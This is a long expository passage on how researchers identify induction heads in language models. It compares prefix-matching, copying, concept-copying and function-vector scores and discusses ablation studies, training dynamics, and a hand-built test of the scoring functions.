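The translation head's copying score of 0.20 seems low for a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output. The copying score bypasses those layers, so it would miss any effect the head has through them. If the head writes something like "the animal that barks", and later layers turn this into "chien" or "Hund", the head is essential to the translation but has little direct effect on either word.

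Suppression can also produce a low copying score. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one trained to rely less on copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with only one head in the other model. Among each model's ten highest-scoring heads, two in the ordinary model and six in the other made the correct token less likely. Suppression is a poor explanation for the translation head, however, because a head that only lowered the attended token's logit would have a copying score near −1.

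The number may also be partly an artifact of the start token missing from the copying test, though Olsson and colleagues don't say whether this affected the translation head.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify induction heads, without the copying score. It bases this on Bansal and colleagues' finding that the total copying score falls steadily as heads are removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent. This is a good reason not to search for induction heads by copying alone, but copying can still be weak in a particular head. Of the two scores, only the copying score hinted that the translation head was doing something other than literal repetition.

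### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues used their tool HeadVis to study Claude Haiku 3.5 and found heads with high induction scores throughout the model. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in middle layers performed fuzzier kinds of induction. The researchers warn that the score does not track fuzzy induction, because it only counts prefixes as matching when their tokens are identical.

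The main example is a head that responds to rhyme. In one text, a line ended in "dream" and a later line ended in "gleam", a word that had not occurred before. The head attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It also performed ordinary induction in the same text, attending from "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

To see what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues split the residual-stream vectors into features, which are directions that tend to stand for something recognizable. If $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $f_m(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, then $x_i\approx\sum_m f_m(i)\,d_m$, and the strength of a match becomes

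$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\approx\sum_{m,n}f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;d_m^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_n$$

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one at the target position. In literal induction, the largest terms would pair "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X". For "gleam", one of the top pairs combined an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound.

The OV circuit, by contrast, worked as it does in literal induction. It read the line-break feature at the attended position and wrote the feature that promotes a line break. The fuzziness is therefore entirely in where the head attends. In the notation above, $A^*$ is "dream" and A is "gleam", while $B^*$ and B are the same token.

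This head could easily pass a copying test, but a token-based induction score gives it no credit for "gleam" because the text has no earlier "gleam" to match. The attributions explain why the head attended where it did in this example, but they don't measure how much the model depends on the head to end lines of verse.

Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

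One head they studied attends more to words that don't belong with the current one. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which makes little sense from the tokens alone. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A score that compares only tokens could detect neither the match nor the reason for it.

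### Heads that copy whole words

Many words are split into several tokens, and a model could copy such a word one token at a time or all at once. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that language models do both, using token induction heads to copy exact tokens and concept induction heads to copy the meaning of a whole word. They compare this to human reading, since people can sound out a word or recognize it as a unit. Some patients with brain injuries lose the ability to sound words out and may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

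To find the two kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues used patching instead of attention. Suppose that a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test works as follows:

1. The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has different tokens before the line break, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
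3. They take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean prompt, and insert it at the same place in the corrupted prompt.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax", which the model predicts one position later.

Both prompts already contain the final "w", so promoting "w" isn't enough. The head has to supply information about the rest of the word one position early, and later layers have to carry it forward. With $c_2$ for the word's second token, the concept copying score is the average of

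$$P(c_2\mid\text{patched prompt})-P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted prompt})$$

over 1,024 names and other entities. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of a word, and measures the increase in the probability of the first one, $r_1$, at the position of the patch. Unlike the copying score discussed above, both scores include what later layers do with a head's output.

To check whether concept heads simply copy several tokens in a row, whatever they are, Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. In all four models they studied, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words. Few heads scored high for both concepts and tokens. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

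However, single heads have tiny effects. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scored roughly ten times lower. The evidence is much stronger for concept heads as a group than for any one head far down the ranking.

### The last token of a word

The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". The last token is a sensible place to look for a word's meaning because it is the only one at which the model has read the whole word.

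Feucht and colleagues measured this with two scores. The next-token matching score is another name for the prefix-matching score, and the last-token matching score is the attention paid to the final token of the upcoming word. Both weight attention by the size of the vectors the head reads. In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated with next-token matching ($r=0.63$), and concept copying correlated with last-token matching ($r=0.44$).

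These correlations allow many exceptions. The third-highest token head also attended to the ends of words, and some concept heads had next-token scores of up to 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. The standard test would miss this because it uses random tokens, which don't form words, and checks only the next token.

A head's layer does not reliably show which of the two kinds it is. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mainly in early to middle layers and token heads more often in late ones, whereas Luger and colleagues found literal copying in early layers and fuzzier kinds of copying in the middle. The studies used different models and definitions, so both could be right.

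### Removing one kind of copying

To test what the heads contribute, Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists of ten words, followed by a second list that broke off before the last word. In some prompts the second list repeated the first, and in others it gave translations, synonyms or antonyms. They used 1,024 prompts per task and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages over unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

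| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Each ablation is a control for the other. If removing any large group of heads caused general damage, both columns would look alike. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because the remaining heads can copy them by the other route. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was largest when Feucht and colleagues removed about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads.

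The lists are a better test of what the heads copy than of how they find it. Both lists are numbered, so a model can find the tenth French word by matching "10." exactly to the earlier "10.". Only the copied content has to change from French to English.

With the top 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy, for example replacing "cases" with "times", and Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent construction. These results fit the idea that concept heads still supplied the content. But the other three models did not produce equivalent code, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b failed to copy any words from a list.

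Token heads and concept heads are also less clearly separated outside the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms too. Feucht and colleagues don't have a good explanation, but they point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt nonsense copying. Even in Llama-2-7b, the difference was smaller for single-token words, where the next token is also the end of the word.

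Patching gives more direct evidence about what concept heads write. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a translation from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". If the heads had copied Spanish or Italian tokens, the model should have produced the Spanish or Italian word instead. The effect was again strongest with about 80 heads.

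In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for the same difference in the weights. They summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads, applied the result to the model's vectors for single words, and tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The concept heads' OV circuits thus seem to select for meaning, whereas the rhyme head's OV circuit copies literally and only its matching is approximate.

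### Completing a rule with new tokens

A pattern can also repeat when the words that fill it are unrelated. After the examples "dog cup dog" and "sun leaf sun", the sequence "pen hat" should continue with "pen", even though neither "pen" nor "hat" appears in the examples or is related to a word in them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied such problems with randomly chosen tokens in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Llama3-70B got 95% of them right after two examples.

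They propose that three groups of heads work in sequence. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark each token by its role, such as "same as the first item". In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the current example and copy it.

To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules:

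| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog cup dog, sun leaf sun, pen hat | Repeat the first item | pen |
| cup dog dog, leaf sun sun, hat pen | Repeat the second item | pen |

They then patched a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carried the token "pen", the answer would still be "pen". If it carried the rule "repeat the second item", the answer should change to "hat". Because "hat" is wrong in both original prompts, general damage would be unlikely to produce it.

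The symbolic induction heads attended from the separator at the end of the prompt to the last item of each earlier example. This is weak evidence by itself, because that item also follows an earlier separator, so a literal induction head could attend there too.

But the two kinds of head mostly differ. The patching score and the prefix-matching score had a correlation of only 0.13, so either score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The patching score correlated far more strongly (0.82) with a measure of function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in a prompt. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and standard induction heads are separate sets. A low correlation across thousands of heads doesn't quite prove this, because a few heads could still score high on both. Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head may be such a case. They only chose examples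 from heads that passed the literal test, so they could not have found abstract heads that fail it.

Removing the symbolic induction heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. In the control, Yang and colleagues had to remove almost all the heads they tested to get the same effect. Unlike the random heads in Xu's test, however, each control head had the lowest patching score in its layer, so removing it was likely to do little damage anyway.

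The heads are also less abstract than their name suggests, because their outputs were similar when the roles matched but still contained some information about the particular tokens. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identifies three heads with the signature of symbol abstraction heads, whose outputs were similar for examples of the same rule regardless of the tokens. These heads would come before symbolic induction heads, much as previous-token heads come before ordinary induction heads.

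### How much attention goes to induction

To find out what heads do on ordinary text, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) tallied where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", such as the first token of the text, where heads attend when they have nothing useful to add. About half of the rest stayed within the nearest 64 tokens. The classic induction target, which is the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, received 1.7% of the non-sink attention, or roughly 0.7% of all attention. Another 1.7% of the non-sink attention went to induction targets that Oskin identified from the model's internal state in a middle layer instead of from the token. If this category captures fuzzy matching, a count based on tokens misses about half of the attention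 that goes to induction.

Induction can contribute a lot even with a small share of attention, because most positions in a novel have no useful repetition to complete, and a head can have a large effect at the few that do. Some heads also specialize, such as one in layer 18 that put about half of its non-sink attention on induction targets. The average share might be higher on code or tables, which repeat more than novels do.

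The count could also miss some fuzzy heads entirely. Oskin treated line breaks as sinks and excluded them, so the count would omit attention like that from "gleam" to a line break.

Matching by meaning also seems to have a shorter range than matching by token. Oskin hid an item in a long document and asked about it, either using its exact name or describing it without shared content words, as "the pet" might describe a cat. With the exact name, Mistral-7B answered about 90% of the questions when the item was 32,000 tokens back. With a description, the models he tested answered at least 90% when the item was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 or more tokens back. This experiment tested whole models, so it doesn't show which heads failed.

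### Three mistakes with different remedies

The simplest mistake is to miss a fuzzy head because its literal score is low. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to an opinion in the prompt. The opinion names an answer, so these could be induction heads that copy it. None of the ten strongest opinion heads passed both the prefix-matching and the copying test, which is good evidence that they are not standard induction heads. They could still be heads that find the named answer by its relevance and copy it.

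Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that copies by meaning. It first drew attention for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also works in sentiment classification and dialogue. Its QK circuit matches "about to give an answer" with "this is the relevant content", and its OV circuit then copies that content, much as an induction head does. To detect such a head, a test has to include relevant content that doesn't follow a repeated token.

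A researcher can also mistake a fuzzy head for a literal one. Oskin's census includes 16 heads that help predict the next token by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current one. These heads look like simple token matchers, but they are also good at choosing among the many earlier occurrences of common words such as "the". Copying the token that followed the occurrence they attended to improved a simple forecast of the model's predictions by about 1.6 percentage points. Always using the latest occurrence improved it by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule based on the text alone improved it by less than 1 point.

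One such rule chose the occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens before it. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' choice could be used, the heads were right and this rule was wrong. In nearly 80% of those cases, the preceding tokens didn't match at all. The heads often chose an occurrence from the same scene or about the same person. In a random block shown twice, nearly every token has only one earlier copy, so such a block can't be used to test how a head chooses among several. Replacing the earlier words with synonyms or translations would test more directly whether a match depends on exact tokens.

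Finally, a head may copy literally but also do other things. The label is then correct but incomplete, and a better copying test won't help. Luger and colleagues found a clear example of a head with several functions, although it isn't an induction head. Researchers had first studied it because it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. On ordinary text, it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776 and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", both of which the model splits into two tokens. The three behaviors are probably not versions of one general rule, because the head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for each.

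Even after identifying a behavior, researchers may not know its limits. Luger and colleagues expected the head to link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the model splits the same way. When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

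## Heads that score as induction heads early in training and do something else later

Researchers usually score the heads of a finished model, but a head's role can change during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some heads scored high for induction early on and later became function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task shown in a prompt's examples. They suggest that induction is a precursor to the function-vector mechanism. They also found that function-vector heads matter much more than induction heads when a model learns from examples, which contradicts a common view of what induction heads are for. Part of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "in-context learning".

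### Falling loss and few-shot accuracy

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt use "in-context learning" in its more common sense of few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to complete a new one. For example, the correct completion of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo".

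An induction head can lower the loss late in a text whenever a phrase repeats. It helps much less when the model has to give the capital of Egypt after a list of other countries and their capitals, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. If the head matched the final colon with the earlier ones, it would promote "Athens" and "Beijing".

Kerem Şahin and colleagues show in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* how much the token-loss difference depends on repetition. In their training data, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of neighboring tokens that had already occurred in the same context. The token-loss difference of an ordinary model with a billion parameters jumped early in training, but the jump disappeared when they calculated the difference only at positions where copying could not predict the token.

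A large token-loss difference doesn't mean a model predicts well. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained an ordinary three-billion-parameter model and a "looped" one, which applies the same block of layers several times. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of a text but was still higher at the end because it started higher.

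### A causal score for function-vector heads

To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a patching test from earlier work by Eric Todd and colleagues:

1. They run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average a head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:".
3. They run the model on this prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from the first step.
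4. They measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

With $\tilde p$ for the shuffled prompt, $y$ for the right answer and $\bar a$ for the head's average output on the task, the score is the mean of

$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\ \text{head output}=\bar a)-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

over many prompts and tasks. The average comes from prompts with different questions, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. If it still helps, it probably carries information about the task.

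Their induction score is the usual one, a head's attention to the induction target on a block of 50 random tokens shown twice, averaged over 1,000 sequences. They divide by the head's total attention, which may cap the score at 0.5, as in the TransformerLens detector. If so, the top heads in Pythia 6.9B, which score around 0.40 to 0.45, put 80% to 90% of their attention in the second copy on the induction target.

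Unlike the induction score, which reflects only attention, the function-vector score measures how a head's output affects few-shot answers.

### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they compared the top 2% of heads on each of the two scores. Seven models had no heads in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The top 2% is about 20 of 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B but only one head in the smallest model, so finding no overlap in the smallest model means little.

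The induction and function-vector scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the model's ability to represent tasks.

To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads "with exclusion", sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the models, with ten examples in each prompt.

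| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, no exclusion | Falls more than with random heads | – |
| Function-vector, no exclusion | Falls most | – |
| Induction, sparing top function-vector heads | About the same as with random heads in models above one billion parameters | More affected in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector, sparing top induction heads | Still falls substantially | Less affected in those models |

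The gap in few-shot accuracy widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so earlier studies of small models could have reached a different conclusion without making a mistake. Setting a head's output to zero and replacing it with another head's output gave similar results.

This is good evidence that large models can do without many of their induction heads on few-shot tasks. If anything, the test overstates how much the models need these heads, because it spared only the top 2% of function-vector heads. The 20% of heads (about 205) that Yin and Steinhardt removed from Pythia 6.9B could have included function-vector heads just below that cutoff.

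The same cutoff makes the opposite result less clear. A typical function-vector head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which is high but outside the protected 2%. So the heads that Yin and Steinhardt describe as function-vector heads without significant induction scores may still do some induction.

The comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because they are ranked by their effect on few-shot tasks. It isn't circular, because scoring and testing use separate tasks. But induction heads are ranked by where they attend, and ranking them by how much they contribute to copying might have produced a different list.

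The function-vector score also misses some heads that few-shot learning depends on. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, as in "2+2=5". With 16 examples, the model followed this rule 86% of the time. After six heads were removed, it never followed the rule and got ordinary addition right every time. None of the six was among the function-vector heads.

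### Ten heads in Llama-3-8B

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3%. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

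Many of the tasks used strings of letters. In the repetition task, for example, the model had to label "X H X H" as "Foo" and a string without the pattern as "Bar". In other tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

They also tested whether the heads' attention to induction targets was responsible. In these runs the heads stayed in place, but they could no longer attend from a token to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples was as follows, where guessing would give about 50%:

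| Task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Induction pattern blocked in top 1% | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (A B A B) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion (A B B B) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Center-embedding (A B C B A) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The word task needed a larger ablation. Removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 69.4%, while removing random heads left it at 98.3%. In InternLM2-20B, removing the top 1% also did much more damage than removing random heads. Blocking the pattern usually did slightly more damage than removing the heads.

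Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit more than removing random heads did on every task where the examples had helped, except hate-speech detection. In the task of telling subjective from objective sentences, removing the top heads reduced the benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%.

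### Can shared heads explain the disagreement?

The two studies' raw results agree more closely than their conclusions. Before excluding any heads, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They attribute the extra loss to heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so some of their ten heads could also have been function-vector heads.

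A few heads shared between the induction and function-vector sets might be enough to explain much of the damage from ablating induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports ablations on similar letter tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the head with the highest prefix-matching score had little effect, but removing more than three of the top heads left the model unable to recognize the patterns. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5% to 15% would mean one to three shared heads among the top 20. That overlap could explain much of the damage, but only if the shared heads were important. Repeating the ablation in Llama-3-8B while sparing its function-vector heads would settle whether it does.

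The blocking experiment seems to support induction more directly, but it blocked a broad set of tokens, which in the letter tasks included labels, line breaks and colons. At the final colon, an induction head would attend to the tokens that followed earlier colons, which are the labels "Foo" and "Bar", but so might any head that infers the task from the examples. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads, which tend to score high as function-vector heads, do something similar. The experiment therefore shows that these heads need to attend to certain positions, but not whether they then copy a label or represent a task.

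The two studies also used different tasks. Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks have two or four arbitrary labels, and the right one usually appears in the examples. Fuzzy induction, in which a head finds a similar example and copies its label, would solve them. Yin and Steinhardt included tasks where the answer has to come from the model's knowledge, such as naming capitals or translating. Induction heads could matter a great deal for the pattern tasks but little for the knowledge tasks.

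The importance of these heads can vary even among models of the same size. In Kapl and colleagues' comparison, removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in the looped model than in the ordinary one. The same was true of a model that had grown during training by duplicating its middle layers. Function-vector heads also remained important in these models.

Overlap therefore plausibly explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Crosbie and Shutova's results are strong evidence that the ten heads matter for labeling patterns, but weaker evidence that they matter because they perform induction. Crosbie and Shutova say they used prefix-matching scores as a proxy.

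### Head 8.17 in Pythia 6.9B

Yin and Steinhardt studied how heads change during training, which is a separate question from which heads matter in a finished model. They scored every head at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply, then leveled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end.

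Yin and Steinhardt's main example is head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B. Its induction score rises early in training and falls as its function-vector score emerges. They plot the two scores on separate scales, up to about 0.4 for induction and about 0.02 for the function-vector score. A function-vector score of 0.02 means that the head's average output raises the probability of the right answer by two percentage points, which is a modest effect for one head.

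Many other function-vector heads changed in the same way. Early in training, some scored as high for induction as the heads that remained induction heads. A researcher who scored the model at that point would have listed both kinds as induction heads, with no way to tell which would later change.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. In the first, induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and the model replaces the simpler mechanism once the better one develops. In the second, these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction score falls because their attention is divided among several functions. They prefer the first, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much. This argument is weaker if those heads still do some induction. They also acknowledge that the first explanation doesn't account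 for function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. In the abstract of the published version, they present it as speculation that induction helps models learn the later mechanism.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

One of Yin and Steinhardt's arguments is that heads changed from induction heads to function-vector heads but not the reverse. They found no induction heads that had started with high function-vector scores. But function-vector heads appeared about 15,000 steps after induction heads, so there was little opportunity for a change in the other direction. The pattern may reflect little more than the function-vector mechanism taking longer to learn.

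Induction scores also commonly fall in ordinary training. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of many high-scoring heads peaked suddenly and then declined. Linking the decline to a new role requires knowing whether heads that lost their induction scores became function-vector heads more often than heads that kept them.

A lower score also doesn't prove that a head has stopped copying. Before settling on their final method, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on attention to the induction target. Its prefix-matching scores fell, but it could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to read the same information from the position next to the target. Head 8.17 was trained without this penalty, but it could likewise have changed where it attends and still do some copying.

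Alternatively, the same heads may be suited to both mechanisms. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, removing just two previous-token heads brought few-shot accuracy close to zero. If both mechanisms need information about preceding tokens, a head that reads this information well might first use it for induction and later for something else. Induction would then come first without being necessary for the later mechanism.

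Some heads may be better suited to induction from the start because of their initial random weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer after 5,000 training steps, when that layer contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122, but the three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five at the end of training.

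Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt take this as a sign that induction contributes to early few-shot learning. But on a task with only a few possible answers, a model can get some questions right by copying an answer from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the same answer as the question, accuracy in two of their ordinary training runs stayed below 3% until step 3,000, although the token-loss difference in those runs had peaked at step 1,600.

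Observing the order of two events can't separate these explanations. In Hoogland and colleagues' training stages, previous-token heads also came before induction heads, but there the circuit explains the order. The best test for function-vector heads is to suppress induction during training and see how those heads develop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a similar experiment on masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Suppressing attention to grammatical structure delayed the ability that normally follows it, as expected if that attention is a real precursor.

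### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for induction. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, starting from the same random weights. For one model, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred together in the context. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once.

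The method reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal can't explain the drop.

They then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, meaning tasks where the answer has to be produced instead of picked out of the question. Examples include capitals, plurals and translation. Each prompt contained five examples. The results at the end of training were:

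| Test | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Abstractive tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Abstractive tasks, answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model lost much of its ability to pick an answer out of the prompt but kept its abstractive ability, which is the ability to produce new answers. When the examples did not contain the answer, it did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. Abstractive ability appeared at about the same time in both models.

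The last row of the table shows how much the ordinary model gained from copying. One task asks which of four instruments a musician plays. The ordinary model got 23.9% right with standard prompts, about what it would get by guessing, and 0.0% when the answer was absent from the examples.

Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and few-shot performance still depended more on function-vector heads than on heads with high prefix-matching scores. Function-vector heads can therefore form without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, as did two more training runs of the smaller models.

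The result doesn't rule out a weaker kind of precursor. HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it, and one strong prefix-matching head still formed over about 1,800 steps. A little induction might be enough to help function-vector heads develop.

A stricter version of HAPAX also left out tokens that only resembled a repetition. This version could hardly copy, and it named capitals about as well as the ordinary model. But it averaged 12.8% on the abstractive tasks when the answer was absent, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Either induction contributes something to these tasks, or the model had too little to learn from, since the method left out more than half of all tokens. The control with random tokens was matched only to the milder version, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

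Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated strings of random tokens into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction scores rose, but few-shot performance didn't improve consistently, and the largest model did best on simple few-shot tasks when trained only on natural text. Removing the top induction heads still hurt performance more than removing random heads, most of all in the models trained only on natural text. So the models with the highest induction scores weren't the ones that depended most on their induction heads. But the top induction heads could have included some function-vector heads.

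These experiments changed the training of whole models, while Yin and Steinhardt's claim is about individual heads. Şahin and colleagues saved their models every 100 steps, so one could trace the HAPAX model's function-vector heads back through training. If those heads never went through an induction stage, the early induction score of a head like 8.17 would probably be a side effect of ordinary training data, but if they went through a weaker induction stage, the precursor idea would remain plausible.

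## Testing the score before using it on a model

Tracing an induction score through training, or comparing it between two models, is useful only if the score measures induction. A researcher can check this without a language model, because the scoring function takes only a sequence of tokens and a grid of attention weights, and the researcher can write both by hand. The researcher then already knows what kind of head the grid describes, so a wrong label must come from the score.

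### Five invented heads

The test sequence is [BOS] a b c d a b c d, where [BOS] is the beginning-of-sequence token. [BOS] is at position 0, the first copy of a b c d is at positions 1 to 4, and the second is at positions 5 to 8. The invented heads include a perfect previous-token head, a perfect duplicate-token head and a perfect induction head. A fixed-distance head always attends three positions back, whatever the tokens are, and a resting head attends only to [BOS]. The other heads also attend to [BOS] whenever they have no target.

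Each score below is the attention to the target, averaged over the query positions that have a target. The previous-token score has eight such positions, and each of the other scores has four.

| Invented head | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed-distance | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
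| Resting | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

A sound score is high for its target mechanism and near zero for every neighboring one. The duplicate-token score meets this standard. The previous-token score gives every head some credit because the token before the first a is [BOS], so a head that attends to [BOS] by default scores at that position. Starting the average one position later removes this error, which is tiny for longer blocks.

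The induction score fails, because the fixed-distance head gets a perfect score without ever comparing two tokens.

The off-by-one script would have failed more obviously, scoring the induction head 0 and the duplicate-token head 1. The programmer's regression test used one artificial pattern, so it covers only one cell of this table. The table also covers mixed heads, because these scores are plain averages of attention weights. A head that splits its attention 60 to 40 between the induction and duplicate-token targets scores 0.6 and 0.4.

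### Block lengths that hide a difference

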